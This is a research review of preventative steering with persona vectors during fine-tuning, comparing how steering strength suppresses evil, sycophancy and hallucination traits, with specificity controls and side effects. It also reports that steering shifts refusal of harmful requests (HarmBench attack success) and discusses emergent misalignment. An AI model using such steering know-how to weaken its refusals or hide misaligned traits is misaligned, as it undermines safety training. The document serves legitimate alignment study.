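Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by asking it whether it would make statements typical of, for example, a psychopathic or narcissistic person. The formula predicted the probability of the matching answer at strengths left out of the fit, with an average correlation of 0.98 over five sets of questions. It held for strengths between −3 and 3 on three of the sets and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two. It broke down with very large vectors, and steering had no clear effect on some other models.

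Combining the two accounts gives a prediction for training. If steering at strength ε cancels an amount κε of the log-odds that the data would have taught, the probability of the trait after training is

p(ε) = 1/(1 + exp(κε − ℓ))

where ℓ is the log-odds after undefended training. This is a falling logistic curve, and it is compatible with the toy model: if w measures the trait in log-odds, a straight line in w becomes a logistic curve in probability. The curve is flat near the top, so a trait with a probability of 0.99 loses less than 2 percentage points when its log-odds fall by 1, while a trait at 0.5 loses 23. A weak response at low strength followed by a steep drop therefore needs no threshold in the mechanism.

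Treating scores out of 100 as probabilities allows a rough check. Grant and colleagues measured evil scores of 63 at ε = 1 and 2.8 at ε = 9. A logistic curve through their scores at ε = 0 and ε = 2 gives 70 at ε = 1 and practically 0 at ε = 9, so it fits reasonably well in the middle, but the real curve has a longer tail. Even a good fit would be weak evidence about the mechanism, because anything that lowers the log-odds steadily produces the same curve.

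The derivation also assumes that a unit of the vector has the same effect throughout training, but Bhalla and colleagues found a case where it did not. To strengthen a model's refusals of harmful requests, they steered it during preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another. After training, they added the refusal vector at a range of strengths and recorded how often the model refused. The curves had the expected logistic shape, but the vector had less effect on the steered model than on models trained by other methods. A vector recomputed from the trained model was also weaker, but by a smaller margin. Their explanation is that when a vector conflicts with the data, working around it lowers the training loss. If so, κ changes during training, and the final curve need not be logistic.

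### Steering strength when the weights are fixed

The most detailed theory of steering strength concerns models that have finished training. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified language model that stores one free vector for each context and turns it into next-token probabilities with a single matrix. Each concept is a separate set of tokens, and the model has learned the frequencies in its training data perfectly. The steering vector is a difference of means, like a persona vector.

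Their results depend on what one measures:

- The probability of most single tokens rises to a peak and then falls as strength grows. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens within it.
- The average probability of the target concept's tokens rises along an S-shaped curve and does not turn back.
- The loss on the training data is lowest at zero strength and rises on both sides in proportion to ε², as long as ε is small.

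The first two results are compatible because probability moves from most of the concept's tokens to the few that the vector boosts most. A count of particular words could therefore fall at high strength while the concept as a whole became more likely.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these shapes on eleven real language models. The curves for single tokens and for the loss matched the theory, and those for whole concepts mostly did. In the exceptions, the most likely next token at some strengths was a punctuation mark, and the text degenerated. They also proved that as the strength grows without limit, a real transformer's output stops depending on the prompt and the loss levels off. This happens because the network rescales activations before each layer, so a large enough vector dominates everything else.

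In preventative steering, adding more of the vector during training should leave the finished model with less of the trait, the opposite of its effect when the weights are fixed. The peaks for single tokens apply to a model with the vector present, so they give no reason to expect a peak in a trained model's trait scores.

The result that the loss is lowest at zero strength applies only partly to fine-tuning. It holds because the model has already learned its data perfectly, whereas fine-tuning uses data that the model has not yet learned. In the toy model, the loss for a given weight w is lowest at ε = 1 − w, which is 1 at the start and approaches 0 as undefended training proceeds. A minimum at zero therefore matches the end of undefended training, while the minimum that Grant and colleagues found at ε = 0.75 corresponds to the start.

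The limit at high strength has a counterpart in training. At ε = 2, the steered model's position along the evil direction settled, varying by only 0.6 units in the second half of training. At ε = 100, the strength at which the model wrote only fragments of code, Grant and colleagues found that the position diverged, reaching −862 in runs with an earlier version of the vector.

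## Does a stronger intervention suppress unwanted generalization more?

Each increase in steering strength that Grant and colleagues tested on Qwen2.5-7B further reduced the evil trait. They ran one sweep on the original evil data and another on the same responses rewritten in capitals, the harmless habit they used to choose ε = 2. The table gives the evil scores of the finished models.

| Strength ε | Original evil data | Evil data in capitals |
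|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7 | 93.2 |
| 0.5 | – | 81.9 |
| 1 | 63.3 | 61.1 |
| 1.5 | 44.5 | 45.7 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 32.5 |
| 2.5 | – | 21.6 |
| 3 | – | 18.4 |
| 6 | – | 4.3 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

The two columns differ by at most 2.2 points where both have a value. The capitals sweep, which has more data points, falls fastest between strengths of 0.5 and 1 and again has a longer tail than a logistic curve. The first unit of strength lowers the log-odds by about 2.2, while each unit between 3 and 9 lowers them by only about 0.5.

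The effect of a given steering strength also depends on the data. Grant and colleagues trained the same model on a milder set of manipulative responses, which gave an undefended score of 34.3. Steering at ε = 2 reduced the score to 1.3, so the retained fraction (the score with the intervention divided by the undefended score) was 4%, compared with 36% on the openly malicious data. The toy model predicts this for data that require a smaller shift.

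In the model that was already evil before steering began, the reduction also grew with strength, from 8.9 points at ε = 0.5 to 88.4 at ε = 9.

### Other traits and other models

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with six other traits and three other models, mostly at one or two strengths each.

| Model | Trait | Undefended | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 94.1 | 56.2 at ε = 1.5; 37.2 at 2; 3.2 at 9 |
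| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 99.3 | 86.0 at 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pirate speech | 87.9 | 0.0 at 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Replying in Spanish | 79.2 | 0.0 at 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Writing in capitals | 97.8 | 0.0 at 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Optimism | 88.7 | 67.5 at 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Evil | 90.4 | 42.2 at 2; 12.7 at 9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Pirate speech | 95.2 | 73.4 at 1.5; 2.5 at 3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hallucination | 99.2 | 98.5 at 3 |
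| Qwen2.5-14B | Evil | 92.6 | 62.5 at 3; 22.8 at 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Evil | 90.9 | 55.8 at 6; 23.1 at 9 |

Stronger steering left less of the trait wherever two or more non-zero strengths were tested. The three style traits (pirate speech, Spanish and capitals) disappeared completely at a strength that left a third of the evil score. Optimism fell below the original model's score of 77.7, so steering removed some of the optimism the model had before fine-tuning.

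Hallucination is the main exception. On Qwen2.5-7B, this may be partly because the score started so close to its ceiling. Its fall from 99.3 to 86.0 is about 3.1 in log-odds, the same as the fall in evil from 91.7 to 33.3. Steering therefore seems to have had some effect on hallucination, but it took a strength of 9 to produce the same change in log-odds that ε = 2 produced for evil. However, log-odds this near the ceiling are very sensitive to small errors in the judge's scores.

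Steering with the hallucination vector had practically no effect on Qwen3-4B. Pirate speech on the same model responded strongly to the same strength, so the set-up was working. Grant and colleagues point out that even before steering, the hallucination data did not push this model towards the hallucination vector, so there was nothing for the vector to reverse. They found the same at five layers and at strengths up to 12. The trait could still be reduced by other means, since inoculation prompting lowered it to 56.3. Plausibly, Qwen3-4B learned to hallucinate through something other than the extracted direction, in which case steering along that direction would do little at any strength.

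Tang and colleagues provide an independent check with thirteen strengths from 0 to 3, on two traits and three models. Undefended training gave trait scores between 89 and 100. At a strength of 3, these remained:

| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8 | 77.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4 | 70.0 |

Hallucination was again hard to suppress. Hallucination scores stayed above 96 on every model up to a strength of 1.25, so anyone who stopped there would have concluded that the vector did nothing. But the scores would also start out flat if they followed a logistic curve that began near its ceiling.

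The two groups agree on the direction of the effect but not on the strength needed to reach a given score. On Qwen2.5-7B, with the vector at layer 20 in both cases, Tang and colleagues still measured 59.8 for sycophancy at a strength of 3, whereas Grant and colleagues reached 37.2 at a strength of 2. For hallucination, Tang and colleagues got the lower score with the weaker intervention, 77.3 at a strength of 3 against 86.0 at 9, but they steered at a different layer, layer 16.

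### Why equal coefficients are not equal doses

The gap between models is even larger. At ε = 6, Llama-3.1-8B kept 61% of its undefended evil score, while Qwen2.5-7B kept 5% on the version of the data in capitals. Grant and colleagues steered all four models at about the same relative depth, a little over 70% of the way through the layers, so depth does not explain the gap.

Measuring each vector relative to the length of the activations might not remove the difference between models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the training pressure along the vector had changed sign by the time ε reached 0.25, but on Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-4B only by 0.75, so by this measure a unit of strength has a larger effect on Llama. But Llama needed ε = 6 to end training with roughly the same evil score as Qwen2.5-14B at ε = 3, so by that measure a unit has a smaller effect on Llama than on Qwen2.5-14B. No single conversion factor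 fits both measures, which suggests that models differ in how much of the trait depends on this direction, and not only in the units of the coefficient.

Usable coefficients also vary widely at generation time. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) adds vectors at every layer during generation, but only at the last token of the input. The output turns to gibberish above a coefficient of about 0.4. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) steers at a single layer and searches coefficients from 1 to 5. For each vector, it chooses the layer and coefficient that bring out the trait most while keeping the average coherence score at 75 or above.

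A fairer comparison holds a side effect constant and lets the coefficients differ. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) does this for steering at generation time. For each method, it uses binary search to find the coefficients that put coherence just above and just below a target, then interpolates the trait score between them. The capital-letters check does something similar for training, and gave ε = 2 for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, 3 for Qwen2.5-14B and 6 for Llama. Such a comparison can rank methods, but the result depends on which side effect is held constant.

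### Learning facts without learning to invent them

In the experiments so far, the training data explicitly showed the trait. In 2025, two of the researchers who introduced persona vectors tested a case where the trait is only a by-product. They reasoned that a true fact looks much like an invented one to a model that has never seen it, so training on new facts might also teach the model to state things it is unsure of.

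They had another model write 1,000 facts about events after Qwen2.5-7B's training cutoff. Each fact was rephrased as 20 question-and-answer conversations, and they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on these conversations. To test learning, they asked about every fact in a new wording. They measured hallucination separately, with the same kind of test Grant and colleagues used for evil. In both steered conditions, they applied the vector at all layers.

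| Condition | Coefficient | Hallucination | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | about 20 | about 6% |
| Undefended training | 0 | raised | 93% |
| Preventative steering | 1.25 | about 20 | 79% |
| Steering only at generation | 2.0 | about 20 | 37% |

The table lists the coefficients at which each method brought hallucination back to its original level. Training had raised fact accuracy by 87 percentage points. Preventative steering kept 73 of these points (84%), while steering at generation kept 31 (36%). Steering at generation also substantially lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while preventative steering left them unchanged across the coefficients tested.

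The intervention worked on hallucination here, but Grant and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both got weak results on the same model. In this case the data contained true facts rather than fabrications, so they probably required a smaller shift, and the vector acted at every layer rather than just one. Nobody has varied these two factors separately, so it is unclear which made the difference.

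The same researchers then steered the model while training it on data that should not produce the trait. One set contained correct medical answers, and another contained the model's own answers, which gave it almost nothing new to learn. Training on these sets without steering did not create evil, sycophancy or hallucination. With steering, evil stayed at zero, and sycophancy and hallucination fell from their normal low levels to about zero. MMLU scores barely changed.

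These runs make strength curves harder to interpret. If steering lowers hallucination even when the data do not encourage it, part of any fall comes from reducing the original model's tendency to hallucinate. When hallucination returned to about 20 in the facts experiment, the model may still have learned some of the tendency from the data while losing a similar amount of its original tendency. To separate the two effects, a study needs to run the same strengths on harmless data and compare the curves.

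### Strength curves when the vector is present

Most published strength curves come from adding the vector to a finished model as it generates text, and in these the trait often rises and then falls as strength increases. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, from double spacing to impersonating Marie Curie, with coefficients from 1 to 20. Trait expression peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell sharply as the coefficient rose. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting ones, kept improving with stronger steering.

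The separation between the examples used to build a vector did not predict how well the vector worked. Across the 50 behaviours, separation had a correlation of −0.045 with the resulting trait score.

Much of the downturn seems to come from incoherent text. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, added a set of "reckless persona" directions to an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B in increasing doses. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and then 45.4%, with at least 98% of answers still coherent. At the next dose the measured rate fell, but an answer counted as misaligned only if it was also reasonably coherent, and few were. Of those few, 87% were misaligned. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) likewise reports that trait expression rose steadily with strength, after excluding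 every setting that raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by more than 50%.

The relationship between strength and effect can take other shapes. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes a sudden jump in how readily an AI agent used its tools as the steering multiplier rose. The study tested only multipliers of 1, 2 and 3, too few to tell a real threshold from the steep middle of a logistic curve.

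When Tang and colleagues subtracted the vector from their unmodified models during generation, trait scores fell below 6 on all three. Coherence stayed above 89 except for hallucination on Llama, where it dropped to 40 at a strength of 3.

Preventative steering aims to suppress a trait, so damage to the model pushes the trait score further in the desired direction. When steering aims to bring a trait out, incoherence instead bends the curve back down, which makes the damage visible. Judged on trait score alone, the collapsed models that Grant and colleagues trained at strengths from 100 to 5,000 would be the most successful.

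### Ablation and penalties

Published experiments appear to have tested only no ablation (α = 0) and full ablation (α = 1) during training. The prediction that weak ablation, with the ablated fraction α between 0 and 1, could make a trait worse is therefore untested. No published experiment seems to have swept the number of directions ablated during training either.

Full ablation can suppress most or all of the unwanted generalization. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on narrow bad advice, which made 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Projecting out the persona directions throughout training reduced this to 0.0% across three training seeds, but it also prevented the model from learning to give the narrow bad advice. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), by Drake and Eberstadt, cites a roughly tenfold reduction in misalignment from insecure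 code when concept ablation fine-tuning was used on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and a sixfold reduction on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

Drake and Eberstadt also tested negative strengths, steering away from the persona direction during training. According to Nadaf, broad misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, while a random vector of the same length lowered it. The toy model also predicts an increase, because at ε = −1 the weight has to reach 2 instead of 1 to fit the data, and the excess remains once steering stops. The steering experiment used one seed per condition, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

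The closest thing to a sweep of suppression strength uses a penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many individually interpretable features. They chose 20 features of Llama-3.1-8B that could both induce and repair misalignment when steered. During fine-tuning on bad financial advice, they added a term to the loss:

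L_total = L + λ · mean of Σₖ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)²

L is the ordinary training loss, zₖ is the current activation of feature k, zₖ⁰ is its activation in the original model on the same text, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The mean is over the tokens that the model is trained to predict. For features that misalignment lowers, the sign inside the bracket is reversed. The penalty is zero until training shifts a feature towards misalignment. Unlike ablation, which changes activations directly, the penalty discourages weight updates that would produce that shift.

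With no penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The rate fell to 21% at λ = 1,000 and to 2.8% at λ = 100,000, but 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher setting. These figures are averages over three seeds and two judges. In a second sweep with the layers after the penalized one frozen, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed close to normal, so most of the suppression did not depend on damaging the text. Misalignment also fell further as Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalized more features. This is the best available evidence that broadening an intervention increases suppression independently of the penalty's strength.

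The curve holds for one pass through the data. When training continued for more passes, misalignment gradually came back even under strong penalties, so a strength that looks sufficient after one pass may not be sufficient after several.

### How far the curves are monotone

A curve is monotone here if more strength never leaves more of the trait. The evil sweep on Qwen2.5-7B is monotone across all nine strengths of the version in capitals, and its fall from 93.2 to 1.4 is far too large and orderly to be an accident of individual runs. The other curves from Grant and colleagues have far fewer points. The evil curves on the three other models have three points each, including the undefended one, and several traits have only two points, which is too few to show a bend. There are no results between ε = 9, where the model still works, and ε = 100, where it does not.

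Small drops between individual strengths are less certain than the overall fall. In the capitals sweep, the evil score drops from 21.6 at ε = 2.5 to 18.4 at ε = 3, with standard errors of 1.8 and 1.7, so chance variation in the answers could easily produce the difference. These errors are probably too small, because they treat 200 answers to 20 questions as independent, when answers to the same question tend to resemble one another. Nadaf avoids this by treating each question as the unit of analysis. The score also depends on which questions are used. On a different set, the model trained at ε = 2 scored 37.5 for evil instead of 32.5.

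For most of these conditions, we don't know how much scores vary between training runs, and the error bars leave this variation out. Grant and colleagues fixed the random seeds, so repeating a run gave identical answers and didn't show how much another seed would change the score. The close agreement between the two evil sweeps is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't replace runs with new seeds. Tang and colleagues tested more strengths but also ran each only once, which they say limits what they can claim about the shape of the curve. Only Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty sweep repeats its strengths over several seeds, and it tests a different kind of intervention.

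## Is the suppression specific, or is training being damaged?

If a trait score falls as the vector gets stronger, the vector may be blocking that trait, or it may be keeping the model from learning much of anything. To find out which, researchers have checked whether the model still learns harmless things from the same data, and whether adding an unrelated vector of the same length also lowers the trait score. For the evil trait, the suppression looks fairly specific at low strengths, but at higher strengths the model stops learning harmless things too.

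### Evil in capital letters

Grant and colleagues used their all-capitals data to choose an intervention strength, but these data are also the best available test of specificity. The researchers converted every malicious response to upper case and left the users' questions unchanged, so each example teaches both a harmful trait and a harmless habit. An intervention that acts only on the evil trait should produce a model that gives non-malicious answers in capitals. A short program can measure the habit by calculating the share of upper-case letters, without a judge.

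Without steering, the model scored 93.2 for evil and wrote 98.5% of its letters in capitals. The table gives the fraction of each value that was retained, along with the coherence score.

| Strength ε | Evil retained | Capitals retained | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 80.3 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 101% | 79.8 |
| 1 | 66% | 98% | 79.1 |
| 1.5 | 49% | 82% | 78.7 |
| 2 | 35% | 59% | 82.6 |
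| 2.5 | 23% | 22% | 85.6 |
| 3 | 20% | 12% | 86.8 |
| 6 | 5% | 4% | 90.5 |
| 9 | 2% | 11% | 89.3 |

At ε = 1 the vector removes a third of the malicious trait and almost none of the harmless habit of writing in capitals. At ε = 2 it removes two thirds of the trait and two fifths of the capitals. At ε = 2.5 it removes equal shares of both, and at ε = 3 it removes more of the capitals than of the trait. On a second set of questions, the model kept 30% of the capitals at ε = 2.5 and 12% at ε = 3, so the exact crossing point is slightly uncertain. Ordinary English prose contains a few percent of capitals anyway, so with 4% at ε = 6, the model had learned practically none of the habit.

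Retained fractions may overstate how selective the intervention is, because the capitals start closer to their ceiling. If we treat both scores as probabilities and convert them to log-odds, evil falls by 2.2 at ε = 1 and the capitals by only 0.9. Both fall by 2.8 at 1.5, the capitals fall more than evil at strengths from 2 to 6, and evil falls slightly more at 9. On this scale, the intervention is no longer selective at 1.5, which is below the strength that Grant and colleagues use in most of their experiments. The conversion is rough, since a small error near 100% changes the log-odds a lot.

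A coherence score can show that a model's output is broken, but not that its training had no effect. At ε = 6, the model has learned almost nothing from the data, yet its coherence is about ten points higher than after undefended training. Coherence stays high because the original model writes clearly, and a model that learns little stays close to it.

### Why losing the capitals need not mean damage

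Inoculation prompting similarly suppresses the capitals habit along with the evil trait. Grant and colleagues trained the model on the same data with prompts that asked it to be evil, drawing one at random for each example from a set of one to ten. Larger sets suppress the trait less, so a smaller set amounts to a stronger intervention. With three prompts, the model scored 32.7 for evil and wrote 50% of its letters in capitals, close to the 32.5 and 58% for steering at ε = 2. With a single prompt, it learned neither the trait nor the habit. Steering was somewhat more selective at milder settings. At an evil score of about 61, the model wrote 97% of its letters in capitals with steering, compared with 82% with inoculation prompts.

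These prompts do not seem to obstruct learning, since they lowered the model's initial loss on the evil data from 3.70 to 3.36 nats per token, whereas steering at ε = 2 raised it. Yet the capitals disappeared in both cases. The model may learn malice and capitals together, so that an instruction or vector that accounts for one in training also accounts for the other. For prompts, this explanation is supported by the fact that a single prompt asking only for capital letters left just 18% of the evil trait.

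That figure depends heavily on the training recipe. With Tan and colleagues' recipe, which differs in learning rate, adapter size and several other respects, the same kind of prompt left 79% of the trait. So losing the capitals shows that an intervention is unselective under one recipe, but not that the model had become unable to learn. The loss is still a real problem for anyone who wanted the model to learn the capitals.

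### Harmless habits with other traits and models

Grant and colleagues repeated the test elsewhere, choosing each strength so that steering and prompts reduced harmless learning by about the same amount where possible. The strengths in the table therefore differ, but the comparison within each row is fair.

| Model | Trait | ε | Trait retained | Capitals retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Evil | 2 | 46% | 98% |
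| Llama-3.1-8B | Evil | 6 | 53% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Evil | 3 | 72% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 2 | 40% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 9 | 96% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pirate speech | 1.5 | 0% | 2% |

On the three other models, steering against evil removed between a quarter and a half of the trait and left nearly all the capitals, a harmless habit, in place. Steering against sycophancy was not selective at the tested strength. The hallucination result looks the most like generic disruption of all the published results, because the vector removed a third of the capitals while barely reducing the trait it was supposed to block. Part of that contrast comes from the ceiling on the hallucination score, but the capitals also fell further in log-odds, by about 4 compared with 3 for hallucination.

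The clearest example of specificity comes from the reverse setup, in which capitals are the target and replying in Spanish is the harmless habit. Adding the capitals vector at ε = 1 blocked the capitals almost completely (a score of 0.3), while the model still learned Spanish (95.1). At ε = 9, the model learned neither. None of the prompt sets the researchers tried could separate the two habits. An added vector can therefore be very precise, at least for a feature as distinct as letter case, but it can lose that precision when it is too strong.

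The test works only if the model learns the habit when trained without steering. In the experiments with optimism and Spanish as targets, the model wrote only about 2% of its letters in capitals even without steering, because the training sets had only 1,000 examples. A low figure with steering would therefore not have shown that steering damaged training.

### Learning other tasks

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several defences on narrowly harmful data about code, law, medicine and security. They also trained models on harmless tasks to see whether a defence holds back learning in general. Preventative steering with an evil vector prevented broad misalignment and kept the answers coherent, but it also hindered the narrow behaviour the data taught directly.

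One of the other defences, a KL-divergence penalty, shows why a low trait score is poor evidence of precision. It penalizes the model for departing from the original model's predictions on any subject. Although it targets no trait, it also prevented broad misalignment. However, the model trained with it learned poorly on a made-up arithmetic task that required it to behave very differently from before.

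Steering did worst in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Adding the evil vector could stop the model from learning the task at all, probably because a model pushed towards evil seldom produces an answer that earns a reward, so it has little to learn from. In ordinary fine-tuning, the examples are fixed in advance, so the vector cannot change them.

Harmless learning survives better in some other experiments. In the fact-learning experiment in Chen and Arditi's *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), the model kept 84% of its accuracy gain at the steering strength that returned hallucination to its original level. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that penalizing a few chosen features preserved learning within the training domain, and that the same features worked for several kinds of training data.

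### Adding the wrong vector

If steering suppressed evil only by disturbing the network, any vector of the same length should also suppress it. Grant and colleagues tested a random vector and the sycophancy vector, both rescaled to the length of the evil vector, at ε = 2. After training on evil data, the model's evil score was 98% of the undefended score with the random vector, 95% with the sycophancy vector, and 36% with the evil vector.

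The random vector and the evil vector raised the initial loss by nearly the same amount, so the large gap in trait scores is hard to attribute to disruption. This is the strongest evidence that the evil vector's direction matters. A similar control on Qwen3-4B gave the same result. For pirate speech at ε = 3, the trait score was 95.2 without a vector, 89.2 with a random vector and 2.5 with the pirate vector.

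The match in loss holds only for the start of training, and the disturbances could diverge as the model adapts to each vector. The percentages are also for ε = 2, and the selectivity for capitals disappears just above that value. An obvious control, training on the data in capitals with a random vector, seems to be missing. It would show whether the model loses the habit of writing in capitals because of the evil vector's direction or only because of its length.

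In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment with negative steering, even a random vector lowered broad misalignment. This misalignment was a side effect of narrow training, so it may be easier to disturb than behaviour the training examples showed openly. The experiment used one seed per condition, so the drop may also have been chance.

### Unequal protection between traits

Grant and colleagues also used each trait's vector against the other trait. They did not rescale the vectors this time, but the two have similar lengths at the steered layer.

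| Training data | Undefended | Vector | ε = 1.5 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 91.7 | Evil | 44.5 | – | – |
| Evil | 91.7 | Sycophancy | 87.1 | 84.8 | 81.4 |
| Sycophancy | 94.1 | Sycophancy | 56.2 | – | – |
| Sycophancy | 94.1 | Evil | 80.6 | 77.4 | 59.2 |

The scores are for the trait in the training data. At ε = 5, two and a half times the usual strength, the sycophancy vector leaves 89% of the evil trait, so even a strong vector need not interfere much with learning. The evil vector leaves only 63% of sycophancy at the same strength, so strength alone cannot explain the difference. Either the evil vector contains something that sycophancy also depends on, or sycophancy is easier to disturb.

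In the data that combined evil with capitals, the evil vector had removed nearly 90% of the capitals by ε = 3. Yet even at ε = 5, a model can still learn much of a different trait from different data (last figure in the table), which a general inability to learn would also have prevented. The capitals may be unusually fragile, or they may disappear because they were paired with evil in the training data. Training on harmless answers in capitals while adding the evil vector would help decide between these explanations.

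### Removing what the model already knows

Slower learning could keep a model from acquiring a trait, but it should not remove a trait the model already has, and steering does. Grant and colleagues took models that had already learned a trait and trained them again on the same data while steering with the trait's vector. Pirate speech fell from 87.9 to 12.9 and writing in capitals from 97.8 to 25.1. With inoculation prompts instead of steering in the second round, the scores fell only to 80.2 and 96.6.

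The same happened with a model that had learned a milder form of evil and started at 34.3. Further training without a vector left it at 30.3, while steering at ε = 2 reduced it to 2.1. Hallucination was again the exception, because steering did not lower it in a model that already hallucinated.

This rules out the simplest kind of disruption, in which the vector only slows learning. Disruption could still erase a trait by scrambling whatever the model had learned most recently. The steered models' coherent answers and the small effect of random vectors on acquisition both count against this explanation, but using a random vector in the second round of training would test it directly.

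### Overdose

Coherence scores do detect cruder damage. Grant and colleagues trained models with an earlier version of the evil vector at strengths of 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000. All four models scored at most 0.3 for evil and 0.0 for coherence.

To investigate the collapse, Grant and colleagues measured the models' positions along the evil direction. Steering at ε = 2 had moved the position by only about 7 units, but the collapsed models ended at −862, −982, −556 and, after wild swings during training, +32. According to the researchers, at ordinary strengths the weights shift until they offset the vector, and the model still works once the vector is removed. With a huge vector, they argue, the point where the weights offset it is so far from normal activations that the model cannot function there.

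The toy model gives a rough check on this account. Extending its straight line predicts an end point of about −820 for ε = 100, close to the measured −862, but about −4,000 for ε = 500, far from the measured −982. So at 100 the weights may have largely cancelled the vector, and the collapse at test would come from removing a vector the network had come to rely on. At 500 the weights fell far short of cancelling it. The agreement at 100 may be partly luck, since the collapsed runs used a different version of the vector.

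Some models lose coherence at a much lower ε. On Llama-3.1-8B, coherence fell from 90.6 after undefended training to 85.7 at ε = 6 and 78.6 at ε = 9. At ε = 9, Qwen2.5-14B lost between 5 and 6 points and Qwen3-4B lost about 3. Llama's lower evil score at ε = 9 could therefore be partly due to less coherent text.

### Side effects on refusing harmful requests

A model can also change in ways that measuring coherence and the target trait would miss. Tang and colleagues looked for such changes in their sweeps with the sycophancy and hallucination vectors by measuring how readily the finished models helped with harmful requests. Their main measure was the attack success rate on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. This rate is the percentage of attempts that produce a harmful answer. They also used StrongREJECT, which scores how much an answer helps with a harmful request, and the unsafe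 prompts from XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe questions.

With the hallucination vector, attack success fell dramatically:

| Model | Attack success at strength 0 | Attack success at strength 3 | Hallucination score at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |

Most of this fall occurred at strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination scores had barely changed. The usual checks showed no problem. Coherence stayed flat or rose slightly, and accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any sweep.

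On Llama, attack success reached its lowest point, 14.5%, at a strength of 2.25 and then rose to 22.0% at 3. Each point comes from a single run, so the rise may be due to chance. On both Qwen models, the other two measures approached zero, but the share of unsafe XSTest prompts that the models answered levelled off at 25 to 30% on Qwen2.5-7B and at 37 to 43% on Qwen2.5-14B.

Steering with the sycophancy vector reduced sycophancy more in most cases, but its effects on safety were smaller and inconsistent. The arrows run from strength 0 to 3.

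| Model | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | Unsafe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% → 11.9% | – | 8.5% → about 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% → 14% | 17% → 5% | slight rise |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48% → 48% | 67% → 61% | 42% → 59% |

On every model, at least two of the measures differ in the direction of change. On Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench results alone would suggest that the vector had no effect on safety, while the XSTest results alone would suggest that it made the model considerably less safe.

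### Lost learning or entangled directions?

Tang and colleagues suggest that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal, meaning that the same direction affects both the trait and the model's willingness to refuse. A simpler explanation for their hallucination results could be that the vector made the model learn less from the hallucination data, which apparently weaken refusal as a by-product. Without steering, the models trained on those data complied with harmful requests far more often than those trained on sycophancy data, with attack success of 61% against 8% on Llama, 72% against 20% on Qwen2.5-7B, and 91% against 48% on Qwen2.5-14B. Learning less from the hallucination data would therefore protect refusal whether or not the persona and refusal directions overlap.

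Attack success fell much more than hallucination, which seems to favour entanglement, but the hallucination scores start near their ceiling, so the vector may have affected both behaviours to a similar degree. If undefended training gave Qwen2.5-7B a hallucination score of 99.3, as it did for Grant and colleagues, the fall to 77.3 is 3.7 in log-odds, close to the fall of 4.0 in attack success. This comparison is fragile, because a starting score of 98 would reduce the 3.7 to 2.7.

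If the vector only reduces learning, all the safety measures should move back towards the original model's values. Tang and colleagues do not report those values, so this is hard to check. Reduced learning does not easily explain the rise from 42% to 59% on XSTest, because the original model would have had to answer even more unsafe prompts than the model trained without steering, which would be surprising in a model trained to refuse. Entanglement or an unlucky run could explain the rise. The experiment did not include a random vector of the same length, which would have helped to separate damage from entanglement.

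Steering during text generation provides better evidence of entanglement. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six chat models towards traits such as self-awareness and tested them with harmful requests. Depending on the trait, attack success rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. They compared each steering vector with the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Under one type of attack, the overlap between the two explained at least 85% of the variation in how steering affected attack success in all but the smallest model.

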